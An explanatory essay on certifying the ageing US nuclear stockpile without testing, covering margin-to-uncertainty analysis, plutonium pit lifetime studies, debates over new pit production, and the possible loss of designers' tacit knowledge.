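A warhead can still be unreliable even with a good ratio at every gate. If a device must pass ten independent gates, each with a 99% chance of success, it passes them all only about 90% of the time. The gates may also affect one another, because a step that barely succeeds can reduce the next one's margin. The reviewers found that uncertainties from simulations of a warhead's first stage carried over into simulations of the second only if a designer intervened.

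Defenders of the method accept that M/U is not a failure rate. Eardley and colleagues argue that the tests are too few and too similar for statistics to be central to QMU. The National Academies found the ratio most effective for tracking changes over time, for example to decide when to replace a gas bottle inside a warhead. It also helps managers see which part to fund first. These are good reasons to use the ratio to set priorities within one type of warhead, but much weaker reasons to use it to compare different types, which Eardley and colleagues advise doing only with caution.

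### Expert judgement in the uncertainty

To estimate U, analysts choose which inputs to a simulation to vary and how far, then run it many times and see how much the result changes. In the work the laboratories presented to the National Academies, analysts varied a small set of inputs and treated every value in each range as equally likely. The reviewers expected that adding more uncertain inputs would almost certainly widen the range of results. An analyst can therefore reduce U, and improve the ratio, by leaving out uncertain inputs.

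The calculation also left out errors that arise because a simulation divides space and time into small steps, and the answer can change with their size. The reviewers found that the laboratories did not estimate this error in practice and had no way to carry it through to the final result. If the steps caused a mismatch with an experiment, an analyst might then blame the simulation's physics. These findings describe practice in 2007 and 2008, and the laboratories may have closed some of the gaps since.

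Raymond Orbach, then the Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, raised concerns about how the design laboratories used QMU. He favoured working with the full distributions of simulated results, without necessarily reducing them to M and U. The reviewers thought such approaches worth exploring but found a similar weakness in them. The shape and width of the distributions depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so expert judgement still affects the answer.

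Eardley and colleagues proposed judging the experts by their record. They estimated from informal conversations at the laboratories that about 24 nuclear tests had surprised their planners with a wrong or unexpected yield. That is about 2% of the nearly 1,200 US tests they counted, or 2.3% of the 1,054 on the official list. They suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme make a careful count and publish it.

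The rate could be too high for today's stockpile, because some tests deliberately explored poorly understood designs and the laboratories analysed the current warheads more thoroughly than earlier ones. It could also be too low, because the experts behind it saw a full-scale result every few weeks and could correct their mistakes, while their successors have never had full-scale results to learn from.

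### Simulations fitted to old tests

Analysts check a simulation by running it under the conditions of a past nuclear test and comparing the result with the measurements. The codes contain adjustable settings, called knobs, that stand in for physics nobody understands well enough to calculate. Users set the knobs to values that they consider reasonable and that best fit the chosen tests. The codes had four main knobs at the time of the 2009 review, and the reviewers called them collectively "the largest gap in scientific understanding" of a nuclear explosion.

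A simulation's agreement with a test used to tune it is weak evidence that it will be right about anything else. Two harder checks are predicting a test that was not used in the tuning and requiring one model to match many different designs. Livermore tried to build a model that explained the test results of a variety of warheads, whereas Los Alamos varied the inputs for one type at a time. Livermore's approach can reveal errors in the model itself as well as in its inputs.

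Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) report in *Pit Lifetime*, a JASON study of ageing plutonium, that the old tests measured some critical quantities to within 1 to 3%, though accuracy varied over the years. But designers rarely tested a warhead at the edge of failure, so the records contain more about normal operation than about the minimum at each gate. An error in that minimum changes M just as much as an error in the predicted performance. Eardley and colleagues call the data on cliffs limited but "far from empty".

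Simulating an altered or aged warhead means predicting further from the test data. Goodwin and Juzaitis acknowledge that the older codes, with correction factors added to match the data, worked best for small steps between tested cases, but they expected newer codes with better physics to support predictions outside that range. The National Academies were more cautious. They saw no clear way to measure how close a new problem is to the ones that past tests covered, or to tell whether the simulation's error will be similar, so experts have to judge both.

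The National Research Council accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was "close" enough to tested ones, and asked them to find ways to quantify closeness. Old warheads with new parts raise the same problem. If a refurbishment changes only a bracket, most people would accept the old tests as relevant, but no published scale shows how many such changes are too many.

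Later statistical work has addressed part of the problem. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) shows how errors in a model combine with errors in the experiments that check it, and how both affect the number of experiments needed relative to the number of simulation runs. It doesn't claim to settle all the difficulties the National Academies listed, which include physics missing from the simulation.

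### What laboratory experiments can check

Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion can reduce some of the errors in U. Scientists can use subcritical experiments to measure properties of plutonium that the simulations need and to compare old material with new. They can use lasers and pulsed-power machines to test calculations of how matter and radiation behave in extreme conditions. If two models fit the old nuclear tests equally well but predict different results for such an experiment, running it can show which model is wrong. Eardley and colleagues recommended designing series of experiments for this purpose.

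The ratio can help managers choose among experiments. In the earlier example, where direct addition gave a ratio of 0.89, an experiment that halved the largest error, from 2 units to 1, would raise the ratio to 1.14. Halving the smallest error, from 1 unit to 0.5, would raise it only to 1. Goodwin and Juzaitis report that the laboratories approved one major experiment after considering which gate it concerned and how much it could reduce the uncertainty.

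Since each experiment covers only part of the sequence, scientists need a simulation to connect its result to the weapon's performance. For example, a laser experiment uses a tiny target instead of a warhead. Even if a subcritical experiment and a laser experiment both agree with their own simulations, the simulation of the step between them may still be wrong.

Progress can also be slow. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues advised against waiting for the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, because its staff would be busy trying to reach ignition by 2010. They achieved ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers, in December 2022. According to a July 2026 GAO report, the NNSA found in 2022 that the main experimental facilities at its laboratories were 20 years old on average and needed continual investment.

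### Failures that nobody has listed

Nobody can estimate M or U for a failure mode they haven't thought of, or put it on the watch list, so a warhead can have excellent ratios at every gate and still fail. Goodwin and Juzaitis called these unknown problems the most daunting and wrote that history led them to expect a major stockpile "surprise" every few years. They recommended searching past tests for surprises and adding the causes to the list. They also wanted outside panels and "red teams", separate groups of experts free to question every part of a design and do their own calculations.

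Eardley and colleagues thought that critics made too much of the problem, since people who invoke unknown failures can block any approach short of renewed nuclear testing. They added that by then designers understood qualitatively almost everything about how the weapons work. That is a reasonable answer for the original designs, which the United States had tested, but it is less convincing for a combination of aged materials and new parts that has never been through a full test. A red team can improve the list but is still limited to faults that somebody can imagine.

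The National Academies warn that careless use of QMU could hide a failure mechanism, or that a change intended to increase one margin could cause a different failure. For instance, a modification that makes a warhead more certain to reach its full yield might also make an accidental nuclear explosion harder to rule out, and an assessor who looked only at the yield margin would miss the second effect.

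The lists were unfinished when the reviewers saw them. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, a representative of Sandia described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized" in the summer of 2007. The reviewers asked all three laboratories to report M and U for every gate they judged critical. That would at least let outsiders with access to the classified reports see where a number was missing.

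## Estimating how fast ageing uses up the margin

An M/U ratio describes a warhead on the day of the assessment. Ageing can reduce the margin, and doubts about ageing add to the uncertainty, so the laboratories also have to estimate when the ratio will fall to 1. The best-documented example is the pit, which the United States stopped making in large numbers in 1989. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, gives the average age of pits as about 43 years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024) notes that the pits in the stockpile are older than any that scientists evaluated in underground nuclear tests.

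### Why plutonium changes with age

Plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a pit, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so only about one atom in 700 decays in fifty years. But each decaying atom emits a helium nucleus and recoils as uranium-235, knocking thousands of its neighbours out of position. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) estimates that the average plutonium atom moves out of place once every ten years. About 90% of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second. The rest leave gaps in the crystal or lodge between other atoms. The helium stays in the metal and collects in bubbles, which stop growing at one or two nanometres across but become more numerous as the metal ages.

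The composition of the metal changes too. About 0.5% of a pit's alloy starts out as plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium-241, which is less prone to fission. After 43 years, about seven-eighths of the plutonium-241 has decayed. Physicists can calculate this change with confidence. In a 2007 study for JASON, Hemley and colleagues concluded that if radioactive decay were the only limit, pits could last from several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the margin.

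Changes in the crystal are harder to predict. Most pits use plutonium's delta phase, one of the metal's seven crystal structures, and contain a little gallium to keep it stable. The delta phase can still turn into the alpha phase, which is more brittle and takes up nearly 20% less space. Experiments have found that the change is slow and does little harm to the metal as a whole.

Scientists were also worried about void swelling, in which radiation damage opens holes in a metal and makes it expand. In reactor metals it begins only after an incubation period, so decades of good inspections would not rule it out. Nobody has found it in delta-phase plutonium. Hemley and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt it would occur. In metals that swell, an extra atom wedged into the crystal expands it more than a missing atom shrinks it, but calculations for delta-phase plutonium give the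 opposite result.

The changes Livermore did measure were small. It expected the metal to expand by about 0.25% in a century. Samples also became stronger and more brittle, though the strengthening slowed considerably after about 20 years. Hemley and colleagues cautioned that these tests loaded the metal slowly, at ordinary temperature and pressure, and that their relevance to an imploding pit was unclear. A change in strength or density could alter how the pit compresses, and the first stage might then release too little energy to set off the second.

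### Ageing samples in advance

Surveillance staff open a few old pits each year and measure the plutonium's density, strength and structure. The laboratories have also compared the results of past nuclear tests that used pits of different ages. Neither method can show what will happen to plutonium older than the oldest naturally aged samples, which GAO puts at 65 years.

To study the effects of long-term ageing sooner, Livermore's scientists mixed ordinary plutonium with 7.5% by weight of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years. The mixture accumulates radiation damage 16 times as fast as weapons-grade plutonium. By 2012 the oldest samples, made about 11 years earlier, had as much damage as the scientists expect in a 150-year-old pit. The scientists track changes in the length of some samples to within 0.1 micrometres, weigh others in liquid to find their density, and pull others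 apart to test their strength.

These samples may not represent natural ageing, because damage and repair both take place in a real pit. If damage accumulates 16 times as fast but repair continues at its usual speed, too many defects survive. Livermore therefore keeps the samples warmer to speed up repair, but heat doesn't speed up every process equally. In the usual model, the rate of a heat-driven process is proportional to

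e^(−E/kθ)

where E is the energy barrier that atoms have to cross, θ is the absolute temperature and k is a physical constant. If warming makes one repair process 16 times as fast, a process with half the energy barrier becomes only 4 times as fast, and one with twice the barrier becomes 256 times as fast. No single temperature can reproduce natural ageing in every respect.

In reactor metals, the incubation period for void swelling depends on temperature and on how fast damage accumulates, as the title of *Incubation Period for Void Swelling and Its Dependence on Temperature, Dose Rate* (2004) indicates. If plutonium behaves similarly, the absence of swelling in a warm, rapidly damaged sample is weaker evidence that a cooler pit won't swell if it takes 150 years to reach the same damage.

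Adding plutonium-238 doesn't speed up the decay of other isotopes. About two-fifths of any plutonium-241 in a sample decays in 11 years, whereas almost all of it would decay in a pit over 150 years. Hemley and colleagues thought the laboratories had accounted well for such differences. They also found that naturally and artificially aged plutonium changed in similar ways, but scientists can make that comparison only up to the age of the oldest naturally aged samples.

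Artificially aged samples are still valuable because they let scientists estimate between measured points instead of projecting beyond the last one. For this reason, Hemley and colleagues wanted samples aged by the equivalent of more than a century. They also hoped to learn which kinds of failure would appear first, so surveillance staff would know what to look for.

### When uncertainty catches up with the margin

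Hemley and colleagues defined a pit's lifetime, T, as the age at which its margin equals the uncertainty:

M(T) = U(T)

Calculating T requires four numbers. M₀ and U₀ are the margin and uncertainty of a new pit, S is the margin it loses each year, and δS is the possible error in S. If the loss is steady, then after t years

M(t) = M₀ − St

The uncertainty grows as well, because a small error in the yearly rate adds up over decades. One way to calculate it is to assume that this error is independent of the errors in U₀ and use the square-root rule:

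U(t) = √(U₀² + (δS × t)²)

Suppose M₀ is 3, U₀ is 1 and the pit loses 0.01 of margin a year. If the rate is known exactly, the margin falls to 1 after 200 years. If the rate could be wrong by 0.02 a year, T is the solution of (3 − 0.01T)² = 1 + (0.02T)², which is about 91 years. The expected rate is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone cuts the lifetime by more than half. Even if the best estimate of the loss were zero, the same uncertainty would limit the lifetime to 141 years.

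At 91 years, the expected margin in this example is still 2.1, so the warhead would probably work. T is the age at which the experts could no longer vouch for it under this rule.

The answer also depends on the rule for combining errors. Both weapons in the table have U₀ = 1 and lose 0.01 of margin a year. The possible error in that rate is 0.02, except in the column where the rate is exact.

| Margin when new | Rate known exactly | Independent errors | Errors added directly |
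|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 years | 91 years | 67 years |
| 1.2 | 20 years | 15 years | 7 years |

Using direct addition instead of the square-root rule shortens the first weapon's estimated lifetime by about a quarter and the second's by more than half. Hemley and colleagues warned that different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes when the margin is low.

Managers can also use the formula to choose between research and a design change. For the weapon with the large margin and independent errors, research that halves the error in the ageing rate raises the lifetime from 91 to 133 years, while a design change that adds 0.5 to the margin raises it to 109. For the weapon with the small margin, the same research raises the lifetime only from 15 to 18 years, but the design change raises it to 41. Hemley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the real stockpile. They judged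 that weapons with large margins would keep those margins for more than a century if only plutonium ageing is considered, and that managing margins mattered more than ageing.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the margin shrinks at a steady rate. If void swelling began at the age of 80, the margin could collapse within a few years, and a straight line fitted to earlier measurements would not predict it. Livermore keeps monitoring its artificially aged samples partly to detect any such sudden drop.

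### From "the first few decades" to 150 years

Estimates of pit lifetime rose as research continued. The Los Alamos Study Group (2012), a campaign group that is not part of the laboratory, traced them from "the first few decades" in 1996 to 45–60 years in 2002, at least 85 by 2007 and 150 in 2012. These estimates mostly reflected how far ahead scientists felt able to vouch for the metal.

Estimates of pit lifetime also affected spending. Martz and Schwartz (2003), in *Plutonium*, described the minimum lifetime as a key variable in deciding the size and schedule of a proposed pit factory. A short lifetime would have meant building a large factory soon.

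In November 2006 the NNSA announced that, in the laboratories' assessment, most pits would last at least 85 years. The laboratories had examined metal from pits 15 to 44 years old and samples artificially aged to 65 years, so the 85-year figure went beyond their oldest sample. Hemley and colleagues, who reviewed the work, put the minimum lifetime for most types of first stage above 100 years and said the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the others. They found no evidence in the old nuclear tests of ageing that would harm the stockpile within a century.

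The finding greatly reduced the pressure to resume large-scale production, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*. In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, an NNSA spokesperson later pointed out that the lifetimes applied to most but not all weapon types.

Livermore announced the figure of 150 years in December 2012. Its scientists had found no void swelling and no worrying change in strength in samples artificially aged to that point. Pat Allen, who led the study, said the country could save tens of billions of dollars in the near term by not building a new factory, though it should keep some manufacturing capability. The Los Alamos Study Group argued the stockpile did not need new pits at all.

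Los Alamos National Laboratory objected to that use of the results. Its *Los Alamos Talking points regarding "Plutonium in Warhead Cores"* called the lifetime of plutonium and the lifetime of a pit "two different things entirely". Livermore had studied small pieces of metal under ordinary conditions, and its article didn't cover every kind of ageing or every alloy under consideration. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the full results. But Los Alamos agreed that ageing did not require the country to replace pits in deployed warheads. NW&M Monitor's *Los Alamos Says Pu Study Doesn't Negate Need for Pit Manufacturing* (2012) reported that Los Alamos did not question Livermore's measurements.

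Los Alamos was right to object. Livermore's experiments help to estimate S, the rate at which a pit loses margin, but they do not measure any warhead's margin. A metal sample in good condition at 150 years is strong evidence against some kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that every warhead will last 150 years.

### Signs of ageing after 2010

Congress later asked JASON to make new estimates of pit lifetimes in current warheads and to judge whether the country could reuse pits in modified weapons (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2022). The task was too large for one summer, so in November 2019 JASON instead sent a short letter that gave no new lifetime estimates in years. The NNSA (2020) passed the letter to the Senate and accepted its findings.

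JASON wrote that independently validated experiments had found age-related changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. The laboratories' assessments did not indicate any impending problem, but JASON warned that their simulations might not be valid for aged pits. In that case, the calculated uncertainty could be too small. JASON also criticised the laboratories for giving research on ageing too little priority over the previous decade.

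The letter described several ways to compensate for lost margin. The laboratories could change the boost gas, the fusion fuel that increases the first stage's yield. They had already done this, or begun to, for weapons in the stockpile. They could also modify the high explosive, but JASON advised care because such a change might take a warhead further from the designs proved in nuclear tests. Keeping several types and ages of weapon would reduce the chance that one ageing problem disabled them all. JASON also urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. Even in the best case, building the facilities and expertise would take so long that some pits in the stockpile would be eighty years old by then.

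Congress then ordered a ten-year research programme. NNSA's *Research Program Plan for Plutonium* (2021) was meant to improve the experimental data behind the simulations, and GAO put its cost at about $1 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2030, not counting facilities and major new equipment. The programme aims to estimate a pit lifetime for each weapon type, because military requirements and operating conditions differ. The U.S. Code's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging* now requires the NNSA to complete the plan's milestones, with reviews every two years until the end of 2030. The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs complained in *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium Pit Aging* that the NNSA had blacked out 40% of the plan before releasing it and was putting off urgent work.

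JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the two-page summary of a longer report, assesses the first five years of the programme. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile showed no loss of the properties that matter to a weapon. After 2010, scientists began to see some effects of ageing in naturally and artificially aged samples. JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed changes "do not call into question present weapons performance".

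That is reassuring about today's warheads, but the summary does not repeat the 2007 finding of lifetimes above 100 years or give another number. The laboratories are due to deliver new estimates of M and U at different pit ages, for each weapon type, by fiscal year 2030. JASON asked for rigorous outside review of any statistical analysis of old data that was not collected to study ageing. It also called for faster work on a new underground facility for subcritical experiments in Nevada, including Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of imploding plutonium. Experiments there would test the metal under conditions much closer to those in a weapon than tests that slowly pull on a small sample. Construction is late, and JASON gave 2035 as the latest acceptable date for the experiments.

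### How the 2026 summary became public

JASON dated the summary 25 March 2026. Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. In July the NNSA sent a copy with the entire text blacked out, and on 7 August it released the summary in full. SRS Watch pointed out in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that public comment on the draft environmental study of pit production had closed on 16 July, so people had to comment without seeing JASON's conclusions. SRS Watch, which is suing over that study, asked the NNSA to accept further comments.

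*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reported that the NNSA was still withholding the full report in September. The summary gives no values for M₀, U₀, S or δS, so outsiders cannot calculate a lifetime for any warhead or check whether the slow ageing JASON describes leaves decades of margin or much less.

### Whether to make new pits

Congress requires the NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. The agency plans to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Liang reports a provisional cost of $25 billion for that plant and a completion date between late 2031 and mid-2035.

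Much of the NNSA's case depends on how long replacement would take. Even at 80 a year, making a thousand pits would take more than twelve years. If the government waited for surveillance to find a serious fault before building a factory, it might have to rely on doubtful warheads for decades. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 2021 that nobody could prove that the existing pits would fail or that they would work, and that the best answer was to make new ones immediately. The NNSA's draft environmental study, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes it, goes further, stating that many ageing pits "will have to be replaced with new ones in the coming years".

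In a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Spaulding (2025) called new pits "technically unnecessary" because existing ones are reliable and the country has thousands more in reserve. In the group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), he argued that JASON's summary supported this view and that the new pits were really for new warheads. He also warned of an arms race and of health risks to workers and people living near the plants.

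Officials have always given reasons besides ageing for making new pits. Hagel (2014), then defence secretary, justified a capacity of 50 to 80 a year by the need for a modernised stockpile, modern facilities and protection against technical failure or political change. According to Physics Today, he also told lawmakers that ageing was a factor, but the basis for that concern was classified. Reusing old pits would not meet every need, because they continue to age in storage and, as Los Alamos said in 2012, some would be hard to adapt to modern safety requirements, such as limiting the spread of plutonium in a fire.

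JASON's summary supports having a pit factory as insurance, but does not settle how large it should be or how many pits it should make now. JASON told the NNSA to prioritise subcritical experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" for future ageing problems. The summary does not support the claim that many pits must soon be replaced because of age, but SRS Watch goes too far in concluding that no new production is needed.

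New pits would also bring their own uncertainties. The old factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado cast plutonium, then rolled and pressed it into shape. Livermore expected a new factory to cast the metal close to its final form, and noted that scientists might have to start over in studying how the new alloys age. In the earlier example with independent errors, a 43-year-old pit has a margin of 2.57 and an uncertainty of 1.32, a ratio of 1.95. A new pit with a margin of 3 would start with a lower ratio than that if differences in manufacture raised its uncertainty above about 1.54. In 2019, JASON suggested that the laboratories explore subcritical experiments on both new and aged pits, which could show how differently they compress.

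## Judging whether designers have lost knowledge

Weapon designers have to judge whether a new pit is close enough to the old ones, or whether a change in an ageing part matters. Until 1992, designers eventually learned from nuclear tests whether they had been right, and no experiment since then has checked their judgements so fully. An assessor who relies on the designers' figures for margin and uncertainty also has to judge whether the designers still know enough to produce them.

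In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, by the anthropologist McNamara (2006), a senior designer at Los Alamos says that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but the important people in weapon design had proved themselves through nuclear tests. He asked, "Now who certifies the experts, and in the future, who will certify their replacements?"

### How a weapon might be "uninvented"

Three years after the last US test, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could partly pass out of human knowledge. Both worked at the University of Edinburgh, and MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on the sociology of technology. Their argument has four steps:

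1. Some knowledge is explicit, so people can write it down, store it and copy it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it fully into words and perhaps nobody could. Most people can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how, and children learn by trying and falling off.
2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics that anyone can look up.
3. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and by working with those who already have it. Skills decay without practice and die out if nobody new learns them.
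4. If design and testing stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge could therefore disappear even though every drawing and report survives.

Later designers could still make nuclear weapons, but they would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this could happen without any government intending it. The US pause in nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, more than one generation but less than two.

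People assessing a nuclear stockpile hope that designers have not lost their tacit knowledge, but such a loss could help make disarmament last. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of this knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

The first step is a definition, and few people would deny the third. People mainly disagree about how much weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, and whether designers can keep or rebuild that knowledge without nuclear tests.

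### What designers said about their own judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapon laboratories about unclassified matters. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One estimated that the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Designers therefore needed a feel for which parts of a program to believe. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design but could not, because he found the subject "too dynamic".

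Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the number at about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos.

They also described judgement as a group activity. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues who had seen many tests, and no design went into production without intensive review. Designers had to convince their colleagues before they could test an idea. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received.

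Production also depended on this judgement. Specifications were never complete enough to guarantee identical copies, so production workers learned to fill in the missing details. When a part had a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement. Many opposed a ban on testing, and the claim that only experts trained by tests can vouch for warheads helps justify both testing and their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but they pointed out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The testimony is therefore hard to dismiss as lobbying, but interviews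 cannot show how much better an experienced designer would have predicted a test's result than a newcomer using the same program.

### Why later countries found copying hard

The history of the atomic bomb is a more independent test of whether explicit knowledge is enough. If it were, a country with good physicists and a detailed description of a working weapon should have been able to copy it quickly.

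The first designers underestimated the work. The initial 1942 plan for Los Alamos called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. As MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent, many of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

Later programmes knew much more at the start, yet all of them took longer.

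| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | apparently not |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

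British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them most of the labour of developing an atomic bomb. An early plan for Britain's atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on the weapon, and the designers had changed the design they had set out to copy.

According to US officials, China later gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can bake the cake on the first try.

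These delays do not measure tacit knowledge directly, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries had different budgets and levels of urgency. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none but gave the work top priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore declined to estimate how many months or years the design task takes.

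Livermore is a cleaner case in one respect, because it could use American nuclear material and Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and its first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so some of these failures may have come from ambition. The first tests of the overseas programmes, by contrast, all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted this as evidence against a strong form of their own argument.

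MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that later designers have the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible, and that some of the relevant skills survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. The second stage of a hydrogen bomb seems to depend less on tacit knowledge than the first. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. They also could not rule out simpler ways of making a crude weapon.

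### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates, but no weapons experience or access to secret information, to design a nuclear explosive from published sources. It called this the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. By 1967 the physicists had a detailed design on paper, and they later recalled being told that it would probably have worked.

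The result shows that physicists can do much with explicit knowledge, but nobody built the device. The physicists did not have to run their own experiments either. When they wanted a measurement, they described how they would make it, and experts at the laboratory supplied a plausible result. This spared them the kind of practical work that had swelled the staff at Los Alamos. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that a country with the will to build a bomb needs not only physicists but also nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

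The task was also much easier than the one today's American designers face. A novice who wants any large explosion can choose a bulky design that tolerates mistakes. American warheads are compact and use special materials sparingly, which pushed some designs close to the point where performance collapses. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that everyone involved agreed that designs near this point require experienced judgement, but its importance for simple designs was open to dispute. So the novices' success is consistent with the designers' testimony. It is relevant to whether another country could make a first bomb, but is weak evidence of whether someone can judge a forty-year-old warhead with new parts.

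### Inside the laboratories after testing ended

McNamara spent six years observing and working at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. An engineer joked to her that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs, and another asked how to save "a dying culture".

She found that testing had been a way of organising people as well as a source of data. Preparing a test could take several years and hundreds of staff, from physicists to crane operators, and no individual understood all of it. Newcomers learned by starting with small jobs and taking on more responsibility in later tests, so this form of training ended when the tests stopped.

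The laboratories tried to save what knowledge they could by scanning documents and recording veterans on video. McNamara watched one retiree annotate data from a 1980s test, which he did because people without test experience might not know what had affected the data's quality. "This is all in my head," he told her. She doubted that archives could do much by themselves. A memo written for a test made sense to the people preparing that test, but later readers may not know what question it was meant to answer.

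McNamara was more impressed by training. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year classified course called TITANS, in which newcomers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior designers. The lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of brilliant successes and embarrassing failures. One young designer, who told her "I'm learning the lore," worked closely with two respected veterans.

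Authority at Los Alamos shifted at the same time. The physicists who had designed instruments for underground tests had been among the laboratory's most powerful groups. By 2000 the average age in their division was 49, and most members of one group had retired. The laboratory's statisticians gained influence as managers adopted QMU, the comparison of margins with uncertainties. One of the designers McNamara had watched in training later spent a sabbatical with the statisticians.

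Gusterson (2005) was less hopeful. He described scientists who had retreated into simulated testing and were trying to train successors to maintain devices they could not test. He called this "involution", in which a science turns inward as its scope narrows. Even a new epoxy in an old warhead could frighten a design team. Yet some problems had become harder, such as using modern physics to interpret data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. Several of his interviewees at Livermore found looking after the stockpile boring, while McNamara saw little boredom among the designers she knew at Los Alamos.

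McNamara presented her findings as a reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Nearly fifteen years into the moratorium, many of the most experienced designers had left, but the laboratories were recruiting and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. She thought the weapons community would survive as long as the government thought it needed nuclear weapons.

This is good evidence against the prediction that the community would wither away. It does not show that the community's judgement is still sound, because a laboratory can recruit well, train people seriously and keep the government's trust while passing on a mistake. McNamara studied how the laboratories produce confidence and had no measure of whether the new designers' predictions were right. Sandia published her paper, though it is frank about the laboratories' weaknesses.

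Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, gave a different answer in 2007, treating tacit knowledge as something that groups can rebuild by interacting. If he is right, a head count overstates the damage done by retirements, so long as designers, experimenters and engineers still solve problems together. An assessor should then check whether these groups still argue over real results, as well as who has left.

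MacKenzie and Spinardi had questioned whether a rebuilt skill is the same as the one that was lost. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age art of shaping flint, but nobody can be sure that their methods match the originals. Archaeologists can at least test whether the flint cuts, whereas designers who rebuild the skill of judging a whole nuclear package cannot test their judgment with a nuclear explosion.

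### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The best-known loss of knowledge in the American programme was in manufacturing. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the Navy's Trident missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had stopped making it by the end of the 1980s. When the NNSA needed more for refurbished warheads, the agency no longer knew how to make it. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and production of the refurbished warhead fell about a year behind schedule.

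According to Los Alamos's own account, published in 2009, staff reconstructed the old process, but the product did not match the original. They eventually found that the process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one ingredient. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records and long interviews with them would not have preserved that fact.

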